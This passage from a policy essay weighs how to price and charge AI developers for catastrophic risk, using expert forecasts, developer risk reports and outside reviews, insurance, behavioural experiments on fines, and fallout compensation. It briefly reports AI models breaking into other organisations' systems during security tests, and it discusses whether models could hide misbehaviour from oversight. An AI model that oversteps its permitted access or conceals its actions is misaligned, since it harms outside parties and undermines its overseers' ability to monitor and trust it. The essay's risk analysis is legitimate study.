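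| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With them, five were still above 10 percent and none fell below 5 percent.

In this study, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so it could be far smaller than human extinction. The percentages can't be added together because the categories overlap, and an AI-designed bioweapon would fit at least two rows of the table. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe.

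The figures may well be too high. The participants specialise in AI risk, and some of them volunteered. Specialists often give higher odds of disaster in their own field than forecasters with a good track record do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, although at least one counted only disasters that killed 800 million people.

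### Forecasts are not about last year's models

Some people in the AI industry have given high estimates of the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going really badly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one of the company's researchers put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10 percent. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in a personal capacity, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such a short timeline is unusual even among people who fear AI takeover.

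Sceptics distrust attempts to estimate the risk at all. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should examine how AI could actually cause disaster, and the assumptions behind numbers that only seem precise. The article doubts that AI agents act of their own volition, but accepts that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with them.

Even if the alarming forecasts are right, they tell us little about what Larkfield's real counterparts owe for past releases. A dam with a 10 percent chance of bursting once its reservoir is full poses no danger to the people downstream while the reservoir is empty. Similarly, someone can believe both that AI will probably kill everyone and that every model released so far was almost harmless. The dam's builders may still have done something wrong while the reservoir was empty, such as pouring weak concrete, but that is a claim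 about how they affected a later danger, and it needs different evidence.

### How dangerous the released models were

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has assessed its own models and let outsiders comment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

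A year later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models up to July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the rating for this kind of risk had risen from "very low" to "low". Much of the company's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do. Staff saw little serious misbehaviour, which is good evidence that there was little if the claim is true, because they would probably have noticed it, but much weaker evidence if the claim is false. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

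METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the assessment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

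The reason for the low risk matters as much as the rating. A drunk driver whose car can't exceed walking pace endangers people very little, but deserves no credit for that. If METR is right, compensation based on expected harm should be small, but a complaint about carelessness could still be strong. The low risk also won't excuse the same precautions in a more capable model, which would be more dangerous.

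In November METR reached a similar view about the danger that AI will speed up AI research until people lose control of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Past models have also done some damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic missed one of the four cases in its first search, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing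 else as serious. These break-ins were far from catastrophic, but they are a reason to distrust any estimate that assumes the safeguards worked as planned.

Estimates of past risk can also change later. The same August assessment disclosed that a gap in a filter meant to catch dangerous requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. A government billing the company would have to choose between the original estimate and the revised one. The original is fairer to a company that made an honest mistake, but using it would also reward a company for failing to check.

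### What a small chance of killing everyone would cost

None of these ratings is a number. "Low" might mean one in a million or one in a thousand, and developers would owe far more in the second case.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. If each life is worth $1 million, the expected loss is $8 billion, or $1 for every person on Earth. If the chance is one in a thousand, there are 8 million expected deaths and the loss is $8 trillion, or $1,000 a person.

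The value of a life is also an assumption. American regulators commonly use a figure above $10 million. The Delphi study's thresholds would imply only $100,000 if a million deaths were exactly as bad as a $100 billion loss, but the study warns that its categories of harm may not be exactly equivalent.

| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | At $100,000 a life | At $1 million a life | At $10 million a life |
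|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | $800 million | $8 billion | $80 billion |
| One in 100,000 | 80,000 | $8 billion | $80 billion | $800 billion |
| One in a thousand | 8 million | $800 billion | $8 trillion | $80 trillion |

The largest bill in the table is 100,000 times the smallest. Regulators usually derive the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks, and richer people can pay more. If a government used a separate value for each country, the total would fall, but an American's life would count for many times as much as that of a Malawian facing the same danger. A single worldwide value avoids this, but it won't match what people actually pay to avoid risk.

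The total also depends heavily on whether it includes extinction, which can account for most of the bill even though it is the outcome people know least about. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people means 1,000 expected deaths, fewer than a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. If Larkfield's catastrophe had meant extinction, its 0.2 percent risk would have cost $16 trillion instead of $2 billion.

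Counting future generations raises the bill further. About 130 million babies are born each year. Suppose births would continue at that rate indefinitely, and we discount each future life by 2 percent for each year before its birth. All future people then count for about as much as 6.5 billion people today, and the bill rises from $8 billion to $14.5 billion. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, the bill is $138 billion. With no discount, it has no upper limit.

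Including future people makes more sense in a charge for future risk than in compensation for past risk. A tax that helps prevent extinction protects their chance of being born. But once the danger has passed, they will be born anyway, so it is hard to see what compensation they would receive or why they should need it.

Each developer's share of the bill depends on whether the developers created one risk together or several separately. If six developers jointly created the one-in-a-million risk and split the bill equally, each would owe about $1.3 billion. If each created a separate one-in-a-million risk, each would owe the full $8 billion. Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At that rate, it would take in $1.3 billion in less than two weeks.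 But a sixth of the $8 trillion bill is $1.3 trillion, more than the $1.02 trillion the company would be worth at the top of the price range for its share offering.

Anthropic has also given 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, mentions the gift among the costly things Amodei says the company has done. At that valuation, it would be worth about $50 billion, which is many times the smaller bill and a tiny part of the larger one. It is unclear whether the gift should count towards either bill, because a debtor does not normally choose who receives the money.

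### Making a later catastrophe more likely

The largest effect of past releases may have been to speed up a dangerous race. Suppose that AI would eventually have had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that last year's releases raised this to 10.1 percent by leaving less time for safety research. That additional one-in-a-thousand chance would be valued at $8 trillion. Even a very small effect on the race could therefore outweigh the direct danger from a model.

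There is good evidence that AI development has sped up. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping to build them. METR's range is wide, about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also redacted some of the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check it.

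This is evidence that Anthropic sped itself up. To hold it responsible for the race, we would also need evidence that its rivals moved faster because of what it did. The company's own account suggests that its rivals are pushing it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its securities filing as claiming that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in automating AI research. Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, but the company wants the whole industry to slow down together. Every developer can say it is reacting to the others, and each may be partly right.

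The usual test compares what happened with what would have happened without a particular company. When developers race each other, charges based on this test add up to more than the total harm. Suppose one developer working alone would create $1 billion of expected harm, but two racing each other create $10 billion. If either dropped out, the harm would fall by $9 billion, so charging each for the difference it made would raise $18 billion for $10 billion of harm. When the models' risks overlap, the test leads to charges that are too low.

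One solution is the Shapley value, which averages each developer's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. In either order, the first developer adds $1 billion and the second adds $9 billion, so each owes the average, $5 billion. These shares add up to the total and treat the companies alike, but they don't depend on who actually started the race. Some people would charge the first developer more for provoking the second, while others would blame the second for choosing to follow. There is also no reliable way to estimate these amounts for real companies.

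Past releases may not have increased the risk. They gave safety researchers real systems to study, and they may have alarmed governments into acting sooner. Amodei defends Anthropic by citing its delay of a powerful model and its support for controls on chip exports. If the company's work had reduced the eventual risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, the same arithmetic would imply that the public owes it $8 trillion. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason to doubt the arithmetic when it implies that developers owe the public.

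### Two larger estimates

The commenter on Soares's proposal who put the industry's bill at about $100 billion a year valued the world at 20 years of its economic output, or about $2,000 trillion. The commenter multiplied this by the 0.38 percent forecast from a forecasting tournament to get $7.6 trillion, which comes to $99 billion a year if paid in 77 equal annual instalments.

This values each person at $250,000, and the commenter called the figure a vast underestimate because it left out the value of life itself. At $1 million a life, the annual bill is about $395 billion. The Delphi study cites another estimate from the same tournament, roughly 3 percent, which would raise the original $99 billion to about $780 billion.

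The commenter also worried that the method had implausible implications. For example, anyone whose activities had a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. Applying the method to past releases raises a further problem, because the 0.38 percent covers everything that AI might do before 2100. Equal instalments are convenient, but treating them as estimates of each year's risk would imply that the chatbots of 2024 were as dangerous as whatever exists in 2090. Companies that released models early would then owe too much and later ones too little.

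The economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 how much it would be worth spending to make AI safer. If people value their lives at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than annual US economic output per person. Jones compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Under most of the assumptions in his model, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of output each year to reduce AI risk, or about $300 billion for the United States, even if the model gives no weight to future generations.

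Jones's figure depends on whether the spending would reduce the risk. If nobody knew how to reduce a large risk, it would still justify a large forum bill, but very little of Jones's spending. If a cheap safeguard could remove the whole danger, society should buy it and spend nothing more. His calculation also leaves open who should pay.

### What insurers will cover

An insurance market could set a price for catastrophic AI risk that neither developers nor their critics had chosen, but so far it has not. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most insurers' exposure to advanced AI comes from "silent coverage", which means ordinary policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional mistakes, that neither mention AI nor charge for it.

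Insurers are adding exclusions, and some have begun to sell dedicated AI policies. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by a failure at a large model developer. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a single fault could lead thousands of customers to claim at once. They think insurers could, with enough coordination, offer billions of dollars in AI coverage by 2030. For disasters such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of control, they suggest other arrangements, including a government guarantee and the kind of developer-owned insurer Trout had already proposed.

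In late 2025, OpenAI reportedly had only about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* adds that the company was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. Even if the insurance covered catastrophes, its price would be a poor measure of the danger to the public, because the insurer could never lose more than $300 million. With a one-in-a-million chance of paying out, the insurer's expected loss would be $300, while the public's expected loss from the same risk would be $8 billion.

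Anthropic warned investors about this gap when it prepared to sell shares. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), it published its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. It amended the statement again on 10 November. The company says that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes its warning that it may be unable to get coverage for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all". A lawsuit filed that November cites the warning about the industry's capacity (Athrappully, 2026).

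The warning in Anthropic's filing is useful evidence that the company knew it might be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and it will be hard for Anthropic to claim that it did not know this when it made releases after October 2026. But the warning contains no probability, and it concerns harm that might happen in future. Companies also list every risk they can think of when they sell shares, partly so that investors cannot complain later. Nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages describe risks, and Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

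Pricing catastrophes is a harder problem for insurers than a shortage of money. To price a policy, they multiply how often an event happens by how much it costs, so they need some idea of what the event is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. A price based only on past events leaves out the last two kinds. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance specialists estimate the odds and losses.

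In 2024 the US government asked terrorism insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Similar exercises could help price future AI insurance more accurately, and might lower the price where a frightening scenario turns out to be implausible. They would be less convincing as evidence of the risk an old model posed, because the people writing the scenarios would know that none of them had happened.

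### What the numbers can support

The estimates make it hard to argue that past risk was zero. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would justify spending up to $8 billion on a safeguard that removed it, so a developer that skipped a much cheaper one would have to explain why. But the estimates do not show whether anyone is owed compensation for a danger that has passed.

Officials need a number to set a tax on future models, but they can correct it as they learn more. They may also be able to rely on comparisons. The Delphi experts thought practical safeguards would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 44 percent, so a government might begin by offering a similar discount to developers that adopted them. This is only a rough guide, because the experts were imagining efforts by governments as well as companies, and did not all have the same safeguards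 in mind. The tax before the discount would also have to be about the right size. A 44 percent discount on an $8 million tax would not persuade a developer to buy an $800 million safeguard, and an $8 trillion tax would amount to a ban on development.

Charging for past risk is the hardest option to justify with these figures. Officials would have to charge a particular company a specific sum, and they could not easily correct a mistake once the money was spent. Even with the same value of life, the evidence is consistent with a direct bill of either $8 billion or $8 trillion. The company's effect on the AI race could be larger than either sum, or it could reduce what the company owes.

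It would be more practical to charge a developer for the precautions it should have taken, as with the $800 million that Larkfield saved. Officials would still need to show that the risk was large enough to justify a precaution, but if the precaution was cheap enough to be worthwhile whether the risk was one in a million or one in a thousand, they would not need to know which figure was right. An accountant could estimate what Anthropic would have spent to find and close its eleven-month gap, though that sum might be very small compared with the danger.

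## Experiments and surveys: what people think is owed for imposed risk

A government that billed Larkfield for last year's release would need voters, and perhaps jurors, to think the bill was fair. Psychologists and economists have studied how people judge payments like this, but mostly in cases where a company had already harmed someone or where the risk was still in the future.

### Penalties that deter nobody

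In 1993, Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people, including a group of judges, to set penalties for harm from vaccines and birth control pills. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce safer products. In another, it would make the company more likely to abandon the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. Someone who cared only about the consequences would choose a lower penalty in the second version, but most people chose the same penalty in both.

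*Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 1999) describes a related test in which the penalty could not change anyone's behaviour, because it was secret and the company was insured and about to go out of business. People still did not reduce the penalty.

A bill for last year's release would be similar, since Larkfield can no longer make that release safer. Many people would probably disagree with the economist's view that such a bill is pointless. But the companies in these cases had injured someone, so the results do not show that people would penalise a company that imposed a risk but hurt nobody.

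In 1993, Baron also studied attitudes to hazardous waste with R. Gowda and Howard Kunreuther. Their participants, who included judges and legislators, preferred to make a company clean up its own waste, even if the waste threatened no one, rather than spend the same money on far more dangerous waste from a company that no longer existed. This preference follows the rule that children should clean up their own messes, even where following it leaves people less safe.

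The preference gives the restorative answer some public support, but it could also work against Shue's remedy. Larkfield's extra $800 million would do the most good in a shared safety programme, but the public might prefer the company to spend it on its own old model, even if that model is now harmless.

### Jurors who ignored the odds

In the economic theory of punitive damages, the award makes a company pay for harm to victims who are never compensated. If a company does $200,000 of harm to each victim and only one in 100 wins compensation, that victim should receive $20 million, of which $19.8 million is punitive. The company then pays for all the harm it does. If one victim in five wins, the punitive part falls to $800,000.

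Schkade and colleagues tested whether jurors think this way by giving three cases each to 699 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona. In the cases, a drug company had ignored the rules for childproof caps, a hospital owner had kept a surgeon at work despite complaints, and a manufacturer had sold a faulty steering system. Each victim had already received $200,000 in compensation, and each company made about $150 million a year. The researchers varied the share of similar victims who ever get paid.

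| Share of victims who get paid | Punitive award in theory | Jurors' average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $894,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $0.8 million | $1,012,000 |

The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few enormous awards. The differences between the jurors' awards were not statistically significant, and they were in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. The design gave the theory a good chance, because the instructions mentioned deterrence and the odds were the only number that changed from case to case. Exxon, which like other large companies had an interest in how juries set punitive damages, paid for the experiment, though the researchers say it bears no responsibility for their analysis.

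Perhaps the jurors cared about deterrence but did not see why the odds of being caught mattered. The researchers therefore surveyed 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, where first-year courses teach the theory of deterrence. In one hypothetical case, the US tax authority had too few agents in Utah and proposed heavier penalties there than in California to make up for it. Seventy-five percent of the students disagreed with the policy. In the other case, a judge cancelled $300,000 of punitive damages against an extremely reckless employer because the injured worker had been certain to sue and win. About 84 percent disagreed with the judge.

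The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the tax question. Students may have objected to treating people in two states differently, and might have accepted a heavier penalty that applied everywhere. The answers about the reckless employer are harder to discount, because most of these students understood the argument that the extra payment was unnecessary and still wanted the employer to pay it.

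This counts against Weil's proposal to have juries charge developers for near misses. The formula requires a larger award when the survivable accident was less likely, but the Phoenix jurors made no such adjustment when the odds changed by a factor of 20. Those jurors had no formula to follow, and jurors given a clear instruction might do better, but Schkade and colleagues see a serious risk that jurors would disregard it. They suggest that governments wanting optimal deterrence could leave the decision to officials. For AI, that favours a tax set by an agency over damages set by a jury, although the students' reaction to the Utah policy suggests that voters may dislike the officials' calculations too.

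### Outrage when nobody gets hurt

If jurors are not calculating deterrence, they may be acting on outrage, as Schkade and colleagues propose. In this account, people's outrage at what a company did, together with the harm, determines how severely they want to punish it. They then turn that wish into a sum of money, and choose a larger sum for a larger company.

Harm enters at the second step, so it affects how much people want to punish but not how outraged they are. In the Larkfield case, this implies that people would be as angry about the skipped safeguard as they would have been after a disaster, but would want a milder punishment. The experiments with jurors all involved an injured person, so this is not a finding about AI, or even about pure risk. It is still a reasonable guess, and it fits how people ordinarily punish a drunk driver who kills someone more than one who gets home without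 hurting anyone.

The account also leaves open how people would react to developers' public warnings. People may be more outraged by a company that hides what it is doing, or by one that acts openly and seems not to care what anybody thinks. Schkade and colleagues consider both reactions plausible but tested neither. A developer that announces that its technology could cause a catastrophe and then releases it is open about the risk, but people may still resent it for seeming not to care what they think.

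A charge based on public anger would depend partly on a company's wealth, because the company's size affects the sum. Larkfield would pay more than a small developer that had taken the same risk. Someone who believes in Shue's second principle, that those with the most should contribute the most, might welcome this, but it has little to do with repairing an unfair advantage.

### Offering people money to accept a danger

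When payment is offered before the event, people can still say no. In the early 1990s, when Switzerland was deciding where to put its nuclear waste, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a waste site in their community. About half said yes. According to an account quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013), people generally thought the site could be dangerous and would lower their home values, but felt that the waste had to go somewhere and that they had obligations as citizens.

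Support fell when the offer included money. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) gives figures from two surveys. Acceptance fell by about half among 305 residents, from 50.8 to 24.6 percent, which is the famous result. It fell by a third among 206 others, from 41.0 to 27.4 percent. The sums mentioned went as high as $8,700 a person, but the size of the offer made no difference.

*The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) connects this to Richard Titmuss's 1970 argument that paying blood donors weakens their sense of civic duty. Economists call the effect crowding out. A resident who would have accepted the site for the country's sake starts to think about whether the money is enough, and decides that it is not.

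But the offer of money may also have made residents think the risk was greater, just as someone offered $8,700 by a stranger to stand in a particular spot would reasonably suspect that the spot was dangerous. On this explanation, residents kept their civic spirit but raised their estimate of the danger. If payment weakens people's sense of duty, a government might do better not to offer it. But if payment reveals a danger that people had underestimated, the lower figure is closer to informed consent, and withholding the offer would leave them unaware of that danger.

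The effect of money has varied between studies. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans and 1,201 people nationally about the proposed site at Yucca Mountain. Annual payments did not significantly reduce opposition to a local site. Nevadans' views depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was, and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely.

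In *The effect of financial compensation on the acceptance of power lines*, Simora reports a much larger German experiment, with about 10,000 observations. Payments to the community made no difference to whether people would accept a new line, while payments to households reduced acceptance. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *Nuclear waste in my backyard*. In their randomised experiment, the prospect of a nearby waste site made people less willing to support nuclear power, but economic incentives reduced this reluctance. They think part of the problem is free riding, since some people want the electricity but want somebody else to live beside the waste.

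Payment can therefore lower acceptance, raise it or have no effect, so a developer can't assume that offering money will win public support. The Swiss case also differs from AI in one important way. Nuclear waste already exists and some community has to take it, but nobody has a comparable duty to accept the risk from Larkfield's successor model so that Larkfield can make $5 billion. There may therefore be little civic spirit for a payment to crowd out. The suspicion that an offer of money is a sign of danger applies more readily to AI, particularly when the company making the offer knows far more about the model than the people receiving it.

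None of these experiments tested payment for a danger that had already passed. Such a payment does not require anyone to agree to anything. People might take it as an apology, as an admission that the danger had been worse than they thought, or as an attempt to buy their silence about the next release.

### A fine that made parents later

If developers pay for the risk they create, they may conclude that they are entitled to create it. The usual evidence for this worry comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*. They followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to wait with the children. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. They dropped it at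 the start of week 17. Averaging the figures for each centre gives the following numbers of late pickups a week:

| Period | Centres with the fine | Centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5 to 16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17 to 20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. One is that the fine led parents to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen if they were late, and they still believed this after the centre withdrew it. Before the fine, a parent who was often late had to worry about an unknown response, perhaps even losing the child's place, because the contract did not mention lateness.

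The other explanation is that the fine changed what lateness meant. The teacher had been doing parents a favour, which decent people do not take advantage of. The fine turned the favour into a service with a price, and people may buy as much of a service as they like. This explains the increase well, but it explains the last four weeks, when the service was free again, less well. To account for those weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a rule that once people treat something as a commodity, they go on doing so.

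The experiment was small, and later evidence is mixed. In online surveys that asked people to imagine the day-care fine, or a fine for under-reporting income, respondents said they would behave badly less often under the fines and return to their original behaviour once the fines ended. These stated intentions are weaker evidence than the parents' actual behaviour, but the surveys also showed very little sign that fines had displaced people's sense of obligation.

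In 2013, the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, with about 83,000 people, had fewer late pickups at its 32 children's centres after it began to fine parents for them. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, report a fall from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had first consulted parents and told them about the trouble lateness caused the staff, rather than what it cost. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. These measures were introduced together, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. Lateness was also much rarer in Asnières to begin with, at about 0.6 percent of pickups, against nearly 5 percent in the Haifa centres that introduced a fine.

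Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, studied how fines change behaviour. They paid people in advance to do a task, and anyone who failed to do it left extra work for a partner. Some people faced no fine for failing, some a low fine and some a fine in proportion to the extra work, and the partner received the money. On average the fines made no difference, because people who cared about others became less reliable when they could pay for failing, while more selfish people became more reliable. When the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, the people who cared about others did the task more often, apparently because they could no longer see the payment as a fair exchange with the person they had let down.

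### When a developer might treat a charge as permission

Suppose Larkfield fears that releasing the successor without the $800 million safeguard would cause a public outcry, with a 50 percent chance that the government takes its whole $5 billion profit. The expected loss is $2.5 billion, so Larkfield buys the safeguard. Then the government introduces a flat charge of $1 billion per model, and Larkfield concludes, as the parents in Haifa may have done, that nothing worse will happen. It would now pay the same charge with or without the safeguard, so it doesn't buy the safeguard.

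The problem here is that the charge is flat and too low, as was the fine in Haifa. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. Larkfield would buy the safeguard under a tax that fell as the model got safer, even if it regarded the tax purely as a price. An economist who favours such a tax wants Larkfield to see it that way. The objection to selling permission is more persuasive to people who think the public's consent matters in itself, and to anyone who doubts that officials can set the right price. That doubt is reasonable when estimates of the risk differ a thousandfold.

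Asnières suggests that keeping a worse consequence in reserve could limit the problem. A government could charge for the risk that remains after reasonable precautions and still forbid a release that lacked those precautions. Developers would then know that the law required more than payment.

Changing the name of the charge may achieve less. In *Fee vs Fine*, a laboratory experiment on people who could take money, some took more once there was a penalty and others stopped. The penalty was better at making people stop when it was called a fee than when it was called a fine, and the increase in taking among the others was similar under both names. This gives little support to legislators who hope that the word "fine" will preserve a sense of wrongdoing.

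Who receives the payment may matter more than what it is called. Kornhauser and colleagues found that paying the person wronged made considerate people feel free to break their word, which is awkward for corrective justice. If this carries over to AI, staff at Larkfield who worry about the public would object less to a risky release if the public were paid. But it is a large step from a laboratory task to a company with investors and competitors. A company may also behave more like the selfish participants, for whom a price was a reason to take care.

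A bill for last year's release comes too late to encourage that release, but it could encourage the next one if Larkfield took it to mean that a developer may endanger everyone and pay afterwards. A government that wanted to bill the company would therefore have good reason to announce at the same time what it will not allow.

### What people think about AI risk

None of these experiments mentioned AI. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) compares what experts and others believed about the danger of AI. The 912 college graduates surveyed put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 2 percent, and AI experts put it at 3 percent. This similarity is unusual, since the public has tended to fear nuclear power, for example, much more than experts do. A developer therefore could not dismiss public concern as ignorance, because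 many people who study AI share it.

But these answers show only how likely respondents think a disaster is, not whether they accept frontier AI development, think they have had a say in it, want developers held liable or want a share of the proceeds. Someone who believes in a 2 percent chance of extinction may accept it in the hope of a cure for cancer, and so object less than someone who believes in a 0.1 percent chance but is furious that nobody asked. College graduates also don't represent the whole public, and their views may have changed since 2023 because AI has changed so much.

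A poll on these questions would need careful wording. Agreeing that developers should pay for harm their models cause is consistent with both the restorative and the forward-looking answer. People who want the public to receive part of the profits from AI may just favour taxing rich companies. Even if a majority say that developers should have asked permission, they may want only a vote on the next model.

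A better test would use Larkfield and the newcomer. A pollster could tell people that both companies are about to release equally risky models, and that Larkfield also released one last year that hurt nobody. Half the respondents would hear that Larkfield had left out a worthwhile safeguard, and the other half that it had taken every reasonable precaution. The pollster would then ask whether Larkfield should pay more than the newcomer towards a joint safety programme. If the second group also said yes, their reason would be closer to Shue's argument from fairness than to anger about carelessness. None of the experiments described here included a question like this, so we can only guess how popular compensation for past AI risk is.

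The answers would help a government design a charge that people would tolerate. The Nevadans' distrust of the Department of Energy and the consultation in Asnières suggest that people care who runs a scheme and whether anyone listened to them, and a payment that most recipients saw as a bribe would be a poor remedy. But a majority in favour of billing Larkfield would not show that Larkfield owed the money, just as the students' answers do not show that the judge was wrong about the reckless employer. If a majority opposed the bill, Larkfield would still owe whatever it owed to everyone else.

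## Past cases: nuclear testing, toxic waste and fossil fuels

Legislatures and courts have had to decide who pays for dangers people never agreed to. The United States has the widest range of examples, covering nuclear tests, chemical dumps, coal dust and greenhouse gases.

### Nuclear fallout: paying the people who fell ill

The United States tested nuclear weapons above ground on its own territory between 1945 and 1962, and the wind carried radioactive dust over farms and towns. People who later developed cancer sued the government. In 1984 a federal judge ruled for the plaintiffs in ten of 24 test cases, but an appeals court overturned the decision because American law generally shields the government from lawsuits over its policy choices. Congress then set up a compensation scheme outside the courts through the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990.

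In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, the U.S. Congress recognised that uranium miners and people downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests had involuntarily borne an "increased risk of injury and disease" for the sake of national security. This is very close to a definition of unconsented risk. But the Act has never paid anyone for bearing that risk unless they also developed a disease on an official list.

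People qualify for $100,000 if they lived, worked or studied in New Mexico for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and had one of 19 cancers, according to KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026). Heirs can claim for someone who has died. Claimants don't have to prove that fallout caused the cancer. Liz Marrufo received the money 38 days after applying.

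Most claims would fail if claimants had to prove what caused their illness, because a cancer caused by radiation usually looks like any other. Suppose a town would normally have had 100 cases of a disease, and fallout raised the number to 110. Nobody can tell which ten people the fallout harmed. A court that required each claimant to show that fallout was probably to blame would pay none of them, because the chance that fallout caused any one case is one in 11. The Act would pay all 110 a total of $11 million, or $1.1 million for each case that fallout caused.

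Congress still had to decide which places and illnesses to include. It left out people who lived near the site of the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Military Times' *Bad actors use bogus offers to go after payouts to families affected* (2026) recounts that the government claimed to have too little data on the fallout there. This was a poor reason to refuse them, because the government had set off the bomb and was in the best position to measure the fallout. A scheme for AI would repeat the mistake if it paid only where a developer had kept good records of the danger.

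Congress let the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act lapse in 2024, then revived it in July 2025 and extended it to New Mexico. KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026) reports that two friends of the campaigner Tina Cordova still do not qualify because the Act does not cover their illnesses, prostate and bone cancer. Supporters of a new bill want to add more illnesses and places, and to raise the payment to $150,000.

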